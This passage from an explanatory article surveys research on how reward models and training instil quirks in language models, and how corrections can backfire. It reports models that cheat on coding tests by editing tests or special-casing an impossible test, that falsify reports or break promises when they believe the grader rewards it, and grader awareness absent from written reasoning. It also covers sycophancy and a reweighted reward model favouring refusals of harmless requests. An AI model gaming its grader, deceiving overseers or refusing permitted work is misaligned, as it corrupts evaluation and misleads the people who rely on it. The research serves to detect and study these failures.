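The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint had broken promises about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they taught it to do so. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader rewards honesty.

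Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents' claims more often in their reasoning, so part of the growth in the gap could come from better recall. The average gap still grew when the researchers counted only responses that recalled the claims correctly. But on each of the ten task sets they had added for o3, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses met this condition, so the check is weak.

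These results come from one training run, and the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The method also took a lot of adjustment to work reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the fine-tuning failed to instil the belief.

### Why a shorter list of faults can mislead

When both checkpoints believed that the grader rewards honesty, the late one broke its promise 9% of the time and the early one 24%. An auditor who tested only that condition would have judged the late checkpoint more honest, even though its honesty depended much more on the grader.

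Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, show a similar problem. Redwood had trained them to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests that checked their code. Its version of gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap on comprehensions of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. After the fine-tuning on documents, this version edited the test file in only 2% of runs, no more than the original did. But counting those edits would have missed a difference in how often the models passed a deliberately impossible test by writing code that gave the expected wrong answer in that one case. Redwood's version did this in 39% of runs, against 16% for the original.

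The same reasoning applies to removing quirks. If a developer found 30 of the 52 quirks in Anthropic's model and penalised each one, the model could learn that its grader penalises those 30 behaviours and stop them for the same reason it started them. The other 22 would remain, and the model could still pick up a new one from a news article. Neither study ran this experiment, but Højmark and colleagues suspect that training against bad behaviour may often change only what a model believes about its grader. A more accurate grader would make such a model look better, but the model would still depend on the grader just as much.

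### Why most tics probably have simpler causes

A model can develop a verbal tic through simple reinforcement, without any idea of a grader, as probably happened with the goblins. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can earn consistently high rewards this way, and they don't count it as reward-seeking.

The auditing game also supports this view. Its model generalised so well because it was trained on documents that listed 52 unrelated features together, and the effect was much weaker without those documents. By contrast, models trained on data without "I hope it is correct" never used the phrase, as we would expect if it were a separate habit.

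A model that cheats may have learned only a fairly narrow habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the OpenAI and Apollo work, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests without reasoning about rewards. Redwood's other model, a version of Kimi K2.5, had learned to edit tests, but its average grader gap on comprehensions was only 15 points, up from 2 in the original model. However, documents about OpenAI's leadership may have less effect on a model from another company.

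The two explanations can also apply to the same model in different settings. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary chat a model might follow simple rules about what satisfies users, but reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. A pet word in chat is therefore weak evidence of reward-seeking. Several unrelated quirks would be much stronger evidence if they never appeared in the training examples and changed with the model's beliefs about its grader.

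Anthropic found signs of both in Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. In some coding environments, the model's internal activity often showed awareness of a grader that its written reasoning did not mention. Suppressing this activity lowered the model's reward, and the main visible effect was a decline in certain habits of style and presentation that graders encouraged. But making the training environments look more like real use also changed some of the model's coding habits while reducing grader awareness modestly at most, so grader awareness was not the only cause of those habits.

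## When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Penalising a quirk may leave its cause in place, and it can also make a different quirk worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues call the second effect "reward bias substitution" in their 2026 paper of that name. In their main experiment, a penalty on long answers made a model more confident and less accurate. They also proved that the tests developers usually run on a corrected reward can't rule out this kind of failure.

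### A penalty on length

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, for 600 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The scores came from the Skywork reward model in which the automatic search had found a preference for triple spaces. To discourage long answers, the researchers subtracted a penalty from each score:

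$$\tilde{R}(x, y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x, y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100},$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the response. They set $\lambda$ to 0 (no penalty), 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. With $\lambda = 8$, shortening a response by 34 tokens is worth about 2.7 points, which corresponds to a 94% chance of winning under the formula used to train reward models.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
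|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the chance that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that its confidence is uninformative. TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the damage.

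One likely reason for the extra confidence is that hedging makes answers longer, as in "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Paris" instead of "The answer is Paris". The reward model also already tended to give hedged answers lower scores. When Fein and colleagues showed it the same wrong answer with and without an expression of doubt, it scored the doubtful version higher only 0.7% to 10% of the time, depending on the set of questions. Dropping the hedge therefore raised the score both by shortening the answer and by removing the doubt.

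It is less clear that confidence explains the fall in accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. Shorter answers also leave the model less room to work through a problem, which could lower accuracy even if its tone never changed. A training run that penalised length but rewarded appropriate doubt would help separate the two explanations.

The experiment also covers only one small policy and one reward model. Controlling length doesn't always do visible harm. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a method that rescales rewards to discourage needless length. The method raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of chat quality, from 77.2 to 92.8, while the average response went from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. Ordinary GRPO doubled the length to 2,343. However, a rise in overconfidence would not show up in either the score or the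 length.

### A correction that looks right

An example with invented numbers shows how a correction can pass its test and still backfire. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of a response, plus 2 points if the response is long and 1 point if it sounds confident. A developer tests the model on an audit set in which all four combinations of long or short and confident or hedged responses are equally common and equal in quality. Long responses score 2 points more on average, so the developer subtracts 2 points from every long response. On this set, length no longer affects the score and the confidence bonus is still exactly 1 point, so the correction seems to have removed one bias and changed nothing else.

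The policy doesn't write the responses in the audit set, though. Suppose that on hard questions it starts out writing two kinds of answer equally often, and that the long, hedged ones are better. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, fully trained policies follow a simple rule. The probability of each response is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $R$ is the reward. With $\beta = 1$, the rule gives these results:

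| | Long and hedged | Short and confident |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0.5 |
| Original score | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| Corrected score | 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| Share after training on the original score | 82% | 18% |
| Share after training on the corrected score | 38% | 62% |

Removing the length bonus lowers average quality from 0.91 to 0.69. That bonus had outweighed the confidence bonus and happened to favour the better answers. Without it, the confidence bonus determines which answer wins.

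### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They classify the correction by whether true quality changed and whether any unwanted feature other than the targeted one changed.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changed | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
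| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

By this classification, the length penalty led to harmful substitution. A contaminated success is easy to mistake for a clean one because the gain in quality hides the new problem.

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, in which case a smaller correction would work better. It can also happen because the feature carried useful information, as length does when a question needs a full explanation, and then even a small correction may lower quality. Trying a quarter or half of the correction helps to tell these cases apart.

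The outcome can also depend on the audit set, because developers use it to estimate how much to subtract. In one of the paper's mathematical examples, the reward model and the starting policy stay the same, but changing the audit set turns a 0.14 gain in true quality into a 0.10 loss.

### Why no audit score can settle it

The paper's first theorem shows that the same correction to the same reward model can lead to success, contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection while every score a developer could compute from a fixed audit set stays identical. These scores include ranking accuracy, win rates and the correlation between reward and length. Even knowing the true quality of every response in the audit set wouldn't help a developer tell these outcomes apart.

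The proof uses a reward that adds up three features: true quality and two unwanted features, which we can call length and confidence. The correction removes length. Four starting policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their responses. If $\rho_c$ is its correlation with confidence and $\rho_q$ its correlation with quality, the correction changes average confidence by $-\rho_c/\beta$ and average quality by $-\rho_q/\beta$. For $\beta = 1$, the four cases are:

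| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Rewarding length also promotes whatever tends to accompany it, and removing the reward undoes this. Quality therefore improves in the first case, where the policy's long responses were worse, and declines in the last, where they were better. These effects don't appear in the audit set, where the three features are unrelated.

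Confidence falls in the two middle cases, but both still count as a change in another unwanted feature because the definition includes changes in either direction. A correction that reduced both length and overconfidence would therefore be a "contaminated" success, so developers should report which way each feature moved. Confidence rose in the length-penalty experiment, as this formula would predict if the policy's longer answers were less confident.

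The theorem assumes that the policy gives a single response to each prompt and that training reaches the exact optimum for its KL penalty. It also assumes that scores and features are bounded, that no feature duplicates another, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. These are ordinary simplifications. The more important condition is that the starting policy's responses differ from those in the audit set, as they usually do when developers rely on a public benchmark.

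If the audit responses come from the starting policy, a developer can estimate what training will do by giving high-scoring responses more weight, using the exponential rule above. The estimate becomes unreliable when training moves the policy towards responses it rarely produced before. The theorem proves only that misleading cases exist and does not establish how common they are.

Some evidence suggests that the problem occurs in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Ivison and others in which the reward model that scored highest on the benchmark RewardBench produced the weakest policy. Such mismatches may arise because ranking benchmarks check only which response scores higher. Doubling every score changes no ranking, but it has the same effect on training as halving the KL penalty. Corrections usually change the spread of the scores, which alone may change how a policy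 behaves.

### How to verify a fix

A second theorem shows that comparing the two trained policies is enough to identify the outcome, provided the developer measures true quality and tracks the other unwanted features. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the same measurements define the outcomes. Its value is in showing developers what to measure. The paper's recommendations amount to five steps:

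1. Estimate the effect of the unwanted feature by comparing responses to the same prompt.
2. Train a policy briefly on the corrected reward, or have an existing policy write many responses to each prompt and keep the one that scores highest.
3. Do the same with the original reward, then compare the quality of the two sets of responses and at least their length, confidence and sycophancy.
4. Report how much the correction changed the spread of the scores.
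5. Repeat the test with a starting policy from a different model family.

Measuring true quality is the hardest part. TriviaQA has known answers, but a developer checking whether a policy gives better advice has to rely on people or an LLM judge, and both may share the reward model's biases.

Tracking more features also produces more false alarms, just as counting more words does. The researchers did not adjust for this because they preferred false alarms to missed substitutions.

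### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. Twelve showed that the trained policy or its selected responses had improved, but did not report what happened to other unwanted features. Thirteen did not measure the effect on quality at that stage. In the remaining five, quality fell in at least one setting. One of these five was the method from Fein and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the review.

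Many of the other 25 fixes may have worked without strengthening another shortcut, but nobody measured enough to know. Although many of the 30 works targeted length, none checked whether the resulting responses had become more confident.

The review also retested a method by Huang and others, which estimates how reward varies with length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, this cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But that figure pools all the prompts, whereas reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the new bias was stronger than the original. On school maths problems, the method made all five models favour longer answers, and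 one picked a correct answer 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%.

### Choosing which features to track

Even a developer who follows every step learns only that there was, in the paper's words, "no substitution within the measured panel". Measuring the three recommended features would not have revealed a word the model overuses, like "goblin". The classification also uses averages, so it would miss a policy that became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones.

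A correlation can suggest which other features to track when penalizing a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the penalty will change them. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and prompt. Penalizing length might therefore encourage sycophancy, but in the training experiment the penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave in to users.

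A broader option is to compare the two trained policies with the sparse autoencoder method that Jiang and colleagues used to find differences between chatbots, since it doesn't require a list of what to look for. Somebody would still have to decide which differences were unwanted.

### Removing a direction from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, $h$. To find the direction that corresponds to length, the researchers average $h$ over wordy correct answers, subtract the average over concise correct answers, and scale the result to length 1. They then remove this direction $p$ from every new response:

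$$h' = h - (p^{\top} h)\,p.$$

The reward model scores $h'$ instead of $h$. The method needs a few hundred examples and can correct a bias against long answers, found in some newer reward models, as well as a bias towards them. One of these newer models, from Ai2, chose a correct answer over a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise but 56.2% of the time when it was wordy. After the correction, the figures were 81.9% and 75.5%. For the Skywork model in the length-penalty experiment, the improvement on wordy answers was about two percentage points and not statistically significant.

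The same technique reduced the bias against hedging. Before the correction, adding an expression of doubt to the correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Afterwards, the effect was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. But the correction also weakened a preference that a good reward model should have. When the Skywork model could identify the right answer, it had scored the direct version above the hedged one at least 93% of the time. After the correction, it did so only 59% to 74% of the time.

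Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and did not change after the hedging correction. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 5 points, which is generous because the top five reward models differ by about that much. The theorem also implies that this kind of test can't establish success.

A better test had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers. On maths problems, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from the oldest of the five models. On AlpacaEval, four of the five corrected models made choices that beat those of their original versions more than half the time. The exception was the Ai2 model, whose choices won only 46.2% of the time, even though its correlation between reward and length had moved almost to zero, as intended. Without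 measurements of other features, it is unclear whether the correction went too far or strengthened another shortcut.

Sycophancy was hard to remove with this method because agreeing with the user is sometimes right. On one set of maths questions, removing the agreement direction lowered the Ai2 model's acceptance of users' correct suggestions from 96.3% to 27.6% and raised its acceptance of wrong ones from 75.6% to 88.7%.

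### Reweighting the training data

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) changed how much each training example counted and retrained the reward model. They used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and 74,508 preference pairs from Skywork.

RM-Bench, the benchmark used to measure the bias, has several versions of each answer, from short and plain to long and formatted. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy comparisons and the plainer style in Hard ones. The ordinary reward model was right in 87.6% of Easy comparisons and 42.4% of Hard ones, which shows that it relied heavily on style.

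The method, called patterning, has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the original data.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions of it that still fit the data, and record how each one does on every training pair and on the benchmark.
3. Use these results to estimate how giving a pair more weight would affect the benchmark, then calculate weights that should improve the Hard results at the expense of the Easy ones.
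4. Train a new reward model with those weights. If a pair's weight is negative, swap its preferred and rejected responses.

The estimate in step 3 is a covariance. If $\phi$ is the model's error on part of the benchmark, $\ell_z$ its error on training pair $z$ and $L$ its average error on the training data, the effect of giving the pair more weight is

$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_z - L\big].$$

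If the versions that do unusually well on a pair also tend to do well on the Hard comparisons, then $\chi_z$ is negative for the Hard error, and giving that pair more weight should reduce that error. The theory holds only for small changes in weight, but these were large enough to swap 5.3% of the pairs, so the method's success at this scale is an experimental finding.

Accuracy on the Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points, to 56.6%, and accuracy on the Easy ones fell by 14.0 points. Some loss on the Easy comparisons is expected, because a model that stops relying on style loses the accuracy it gained from style. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from 45 points to 17, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

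The largest side effect was on requests that sound dangerous but should be answered. In the Easy comparisons, the reward model scored a full answer above a short refusal 52.2% of the time, down from 96.3%. A policy trained on this reward model might therefore learn to refuse harmless requests.

Wang and colleagues traced much of the problem to 2,112 training pairs in which people or models had rejected a refusal in favor of an answer at least twice as long. Their weights averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 across all the data. More than a quarter had negative weights, and swapping the responses in those pairs taught the model that refusing was better. Resetting all 2,112 weights to 1 shrank the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3 and preserved the gain on the Hard comparisons.

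A more detailed target had separate Easy, Normal and Hard goals for five kinds of prompt. It nearly eliminated the refusal problem and still raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points. But accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was not part of the target, fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

Removing a direction takes a few hundred examples and access to the reward model's internals, while patterning took about 2,000 hours of computing on advanced chips, plus retraining. Patterning's weights can be reused in other models, though. Those calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in a Llama model. Patterning also makes side effects easier to investigate, because each weight belongs to a training pair that a person can read.

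Their headline results aren't directly comparable because they come from different tests. For patterning, the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the improvement, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Both benchmarks score the reward model on fixed responses, so the evidence for patterning is also one step further from a trained policy. Training a policy on the reweighted reward model would show whether the policy writes better answers or merely replaces long answers with unnecessary refusals.

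## How shortcuts grow over repeated training, and when detection comes

Lamparth and colleagues tested their length penalty in single training runs, but developers often train a model in several rounds and then use its responses to train the next model. Even a small bias in the reward can therefore affect training many times. The faster a habit grows over those rounds, the less time a developer has to find it.

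### How little biased data it takes

In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measured how many biased comparisons it takes to bias a reward model. They started with up to 71,600 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, leaving out those with bold type or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had one of these formats and the rejected response was the same text without it. They tested each reward model on 200 such pairs per format. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version about half the time.

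| Biased pairs added | Bold version chosen | List version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

In a dataset of this size, 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. Each result has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the first increase for bold type could be chance, but the increase for lists is too large to be.

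Ordinary preference data is probably harder to bias than these percentages suggest. The researchers had removed every other pair with a list, so the added pairs were the only direct evidence about lists, and they all pointed the same way. Normally, thousands of other pairs with lists would dilute 100 biased ones. This dilution is weaker for rare words. "Goblin" might appear in only a few dozen pairs, and by chance it could be in the winning response in most of them.

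### Three rounds of preference training

The researchers then trained policies on a reward model that had learned both biases. It chose the bold version 83% of the time and the list version 80%. They compared two ways of using the same 60,000 prompts. In the offline setup, the SFT model wrote five responses to every prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the policy learned from the best and worst through direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the online setup, they split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and the updated policy from each round wrote the responses for the next.

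After one round, the online policy used bold type and lists about as much as the offline policy did after training on all 60,000 prompts, and later rounds increased its use of both. Tripling the number of responses from the old model had therefore added little, while training on new responses from a model that already had the habit kept strengthening it. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also trains on the policy's latest responses, produced a stronger bias than the offline version. Best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several responses, exploited the bias without changing the policy.

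The KL penalty may have allowed more drift in the online version, because the researchers reset its starting point to the latest policy at each round. Suppose a feature adds $b$ points to the score and nothing else about the response matters. By the exponential rule for fully trained policies, each round multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{b/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. After $k$ rounds,

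$$\text{odds}_k = \text{odds}_0\, e^{kb/\beta}.$$

One round with a penalty $k$ times weaker would give the same result. If $b$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, a habit that starts in 1% of responses reaches 2.7% after one round, 6.9% after two and 17% after three. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, but the calculation shows why a penalty that looks strict in each round can allow a large change overall.

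A policy can also learn a format that the reward model doesn't score higher in itself. In a separate offline experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy using the reward model that was trained without biased pairs and had chosen the list version only 51% of the time. The policy still used more lists and bold type than before. Responses with lists may have scored higher for other reasons, such as being more thorough, and training may have reinforced the lists along with the better content.

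Collecting new comparisons between training rounds doesn't necessarily help. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that preference data drawn from a model's own outputs can carry the model's bias into the reward.

### How well an early checkpoint predicts the final model

Murray and colleagues found that the later stages of Tülu 3's training strengthened some habits and weakened others. If developers could tell from an early checkpoint which habits would last, they could deal with them before spending money on the remaining stages.

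Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this for one kind of sycophancy, using 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages, each running from early pretraining to a released model. In each trial, a user describes a situation, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and asks whether it was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the model's first answer themselves so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then disagrees, and the model answers again.

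Models sometimes change their answers even without pressure, so the researchers also ran trials in which the user made a neutral remark instead of disagreeing. They measured how much more often the model abandoned its answer when the user disagreed. For OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, a stage between the main pretraining and SFT in which Ai2 introduced instruction-style data. This fits Rosser and Lee's suspicion that OLMo 3 learned many of its assistant habits before SFT.

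Later training changed average sycophancy by about 15 points or less. The Instruct version became less likely to give in, while the Think version, which reasons before answering, became more likely to. Across 29 lineages, the median change from base to final model was 11 points. So for many of these models, testing the base model would have given a rough idea of the final model's average sycophancy.

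It would have been much less useful for predicting which questions the final model would give in on. The researchers used 240 situations and tried to predict how strongly the final model would react to pressure on each. They first made the prediction from a checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added its reactions to pressure. The improvement is

$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{error with the reactions to pressure}}{\text{error without them}},$$

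where the error is the sum of squared errors on situations not used to fit the prediction. A value of 1 means that the checkpoint's reactions predict the final model's perfectly, and 0 means that they add nothing. OLMo-3 7B had these results:

| Checkpoint | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and mid-training | 0.15 at most | 0.15 at most |
| After SFT | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| After DPO | 0.92 | 0.91 |

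The high values after DPO are not very surprising, since little training remained. The low values before SFT matter more for an audit, because a developer who monitored only the 24 worst of the 240 situations from an early checkpoint could miss most of the final model's worst failures. Running the full set again after SFT and after preference training would be safer.

Testing a related model doesn't solve the problem either. For Tülu-3 8B, its own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while another model trained from the same base removed 19%. A company that releases two models from one base therefore needs to audit both. Results can differ for models that skip SFT. In five versions of OLMo-3 7B that Ai2 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, the base removed between 33% and 94% of the error.

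These experiments show that a habit's average strength can stay fairly stable while the prompts that trigger it change. They measured one-word moral verdicts, so they can't show whether pet phrases develop the same way.

### Why detection gets cheaper as a habit spreads

A simple model shows how growth affects the cost of finding a habit. Suppose its incidence grows by a constant factor $g$ with each generation of models:

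$$p_k = p_0\, g^k.$$

Constant growth is an assumption. A real habit may spread faster over time, level off or fade, and even the use of "goblin" grew at very different rates under different personalities. This illustration uses $g = 2.75$, the rise in "goblin" after the launch of GPT-5.1, and a habit that starts in 0.01% of responses.

The table uses the $3/p$ rule to estimate how many responses someone would need to read for a 95% chance of seeing the habit at least once. It also shows the probability of seeing the habit at least three times in 3,000 responses from each generation, since three occurrences might be enough to suspect a pattern.

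| Generation | Incidence | Responses needed to see it once | Chance of seeing it three times in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01% | 30,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 11,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.08% | 4,000 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.21% | 1,400 | 95% |

The sample needed to detect the habit shrinks at the same rate as the habit grows. If the company's models write a billion responses a week, the habit will have spread from 100,000 of those responses to about 2.1 million by the time a sample of 1,400 is enough to detect it. A reviewer who can read only a fixed number of responses will therefore probably notice the habit late, however carefully they read.

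A larger early sample needn't be expensive if an LLM reads it. At the prices Lambert gives for comparing two responses, 30,000 checks would cost at least $30,000 with people but less than $300 with an LLM judge. A text search would cost even less, but it would find only words that somebody had thought to look for.

The result also depends heavily on $g$. If the habit grew by only 20% per generation, it would appear in 0.017% of responses after three generations. If it shrank by 20% per generation, it would fall to 0.005%, and finding it would take about 59,000 responses instead of 30,000, though there would be less reason to look for it. One measurement can't distinguish these cases, so an auditor has to compare at least two generations, which takes much larger samples.

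### Why the next model inherits the habit

A developer also needs time to trace and fix a habit after noticing it, and the next model may already be in training. Suppose a company releases a model every $T$ months and uses the relevant training data and rewards $L$ months before each release. If it takes $F$ months after a release to find the habit and fix its source, the $j$-th model after that one inherits the habit when

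$$jT - L < F.$$

The left side is the month, counted from the original release, when that model's relevant training happens. With a release every two months, a three-month lead and a two-month fix, the next two models inherit the habit. At 2.75-fold growth per generation, the habit is about 7.6 times as common in the second as in the model where the company found it.

Fixing the source on release day would be too late for the next model, which was trained with the faulty data or reward a month earlier. This is roughly what happened with GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI traced the goblin habit to its source. To keep the habit out of the next model in the example, the company would have to find and fix it at least a month before releasing the current one, so it would have to find it at a checkpoint or earlier.

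The lead time depends on where the habit comes from. If it comes from SFT examples, a model still in pretraining can avoid it, because the company can clean the examples first. The lead time is much longer if the habit comes from web text already used for pretraining, though later training may weaken the habit. Filtering the SFT data partway through training can also help if the model hasn't already learned the habit from another source.

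### Three days at Xiaomi

A developer can sometimes repair a released service within days. Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026. At 6 a.m. China time on 25 September, it replaced the model behind its API, the interface programmers use, because the original repeated tool calls. Wu and colleagues report that the company published a diagnosis two days later.

Repeating a tool call, such as a search, is an action rather than a verbal tic, and it is easier to define. Xiaomi counted a repetition when one response called the same tool more than once with identical arguments, after putting the arguments into a standard format. Searching for "Paris weather" twice in a response counts, but searching for "Paris weather" and then "weather in Paris" doesn't, nor does repeating a search in a later turn. The rates varied with the agent framework, the software through which the model used its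 tools, so testing with only one framework could have been misleading.

The short delay limited how many API users encountered the fault, but replacing a service doesn't necessarily remove the cause. Three days is probably too short to rebuild the training data and retrain a large model from an early stage. A later MiMo model could therefore have the same problem unless Xiaomi corrected whatever in training caused the repetition.

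Xiaomi also couldn't replace copies outside its control. It had open-sourced the model at launch, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026), so anyone who had already downloaded the weights would keep the original version until they chose to replace it.

### Text that nobody can recall

Habits can last much longer once they spread through public text. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) analysed 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and counted punctuation and wording typical of AI, including 27 words and phrases such as "delve", "crucial" and "tapestry". The table gives six-month averages per 10,000 words from the study's chart, *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked since the release*. "Negative parallelism" means phrasing like "not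 a tool but a partner".

| Period | Em dashes | Oxford commas | AI vocabulary | Negative parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 5.79 | 34.04 | 11.94 | 0.87 |
| Late 2023 | 4.20 | 42.57 | 21.42 | 1.88 |
| Early 2024 | 5.32 | 46.25 | 25.66 | 1.90 |
| Late 2024 | 4.58 | 44.06 | 23.56 | 2.08 |
| Early 2025 | 6.30 | 48.35 | 24.79 | 2.52 |
| Late 2025 | 8.58 | 51.08 | 28.15 | 2.72 |
| Early 2026 | 11.19 | 55.51 | 26.02 | 2.36 |

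Since late 2024, em dashes have grown at close to the constant rate in the simple model, rising by 38%, 36% and 30% in successive half-years. The other measures have not grown as steadily, and in the last half-year AI vocabulary fell by 8% and negative parallelism by 13%, though one decline could easily be temporary. The vocabulary count may stop rising even if AI writes a growing share of the web, since Roongta and colleagues found that the typical recent model doesn't overuse "delve" or "tapestry".

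The counts can't show how much of the change came directly from AI. People may have adopted the same style, and words such as "key", "significant" and "valuable" are common in ordinary marketing. The mix of pages may also have changed. The chart covers only pages published after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center could identify those only from a publication date in the page's code, which 10% to 15% of pages have. These pages are not a random sample of the web.

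The study also measured only what people publish, so it doesn't show what later models learn from it. A company that pretrains a model on pages from 2026 will find more em dashes in them than in pages from 2023, unless it filters or reweights the data. Later training can override any tendency to overuse them, as it apparently did in Meta's Llama models, but each company that uses the pages has to deal with the problem separately.

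### What each check costs and what can still be undone

Checks at different points in training cost different amounts and leave different options if they find a problem.

| Point of the check | Main cost | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, before use | Counting features is cheap, but deciding which examples to change takes judgement | Correct the examples before any model learns from them |
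| Reward, before reinforcement learning | A few hundred matched pairs per feature, repeated across topics | Correct or retrain the reward model before the policy uses it |
| Checkpoints during training | Thousands of new responses, plus time to read them | Return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the later training |
| After release | Users report obvious problems for free, but tracing them is expensive | Repair or replace the service and protect models that have not yet used the faulty data or reward |

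A data check comes early enough to prevent the whole problem, but a crude correction can make the reward model less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed every preference pair containing bold type or lists, they lost 57% of their data. The resulting reward model had almost no preference for either format, but its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. A training method that separated format from quality in the score reduced how often the model chose bold versions from 89.0% to 50.5%, and list versions from 92.5% to 53.0%. Accuracy on the difficult comparisons rose slightly, from 71.4% to 72.8%.

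A reward check can reveal problems that look negligible in the data. An auditor might ignore 100 biased pairs among 71,600, but a test with 200 matched pairs would show their effect on the reward model's preference for lists. The check takes little compute because it only requires scoring existing text. However, the check would have passed the reward model that had no preference for lists but still led its policy to use more of them.

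Auditing checkpoints can reveal that kind of failure because the developer examines what the policy writes. This takes more work, and the developer may have to repeat every stage completed before the check. Returning to the SFT checkpoint may be enough if a habit first appears during DPO, but if it was already present after SFT, the developer has to go back further or try to train it out. Saving a checkpoint before each stage is therefore useful even if nobody has time to audit them all.

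After release, the quickest remedy is often to restore the previous model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about 24 hours. This works well when the latest update introduced the problem, but less well when a habit has grown over several generations, because the previous model has it too. In the example with 2.75-fold growth, going back one generation would reduce the incidence from 0.21% to 0.08%, still nearly eight times the starting rate.
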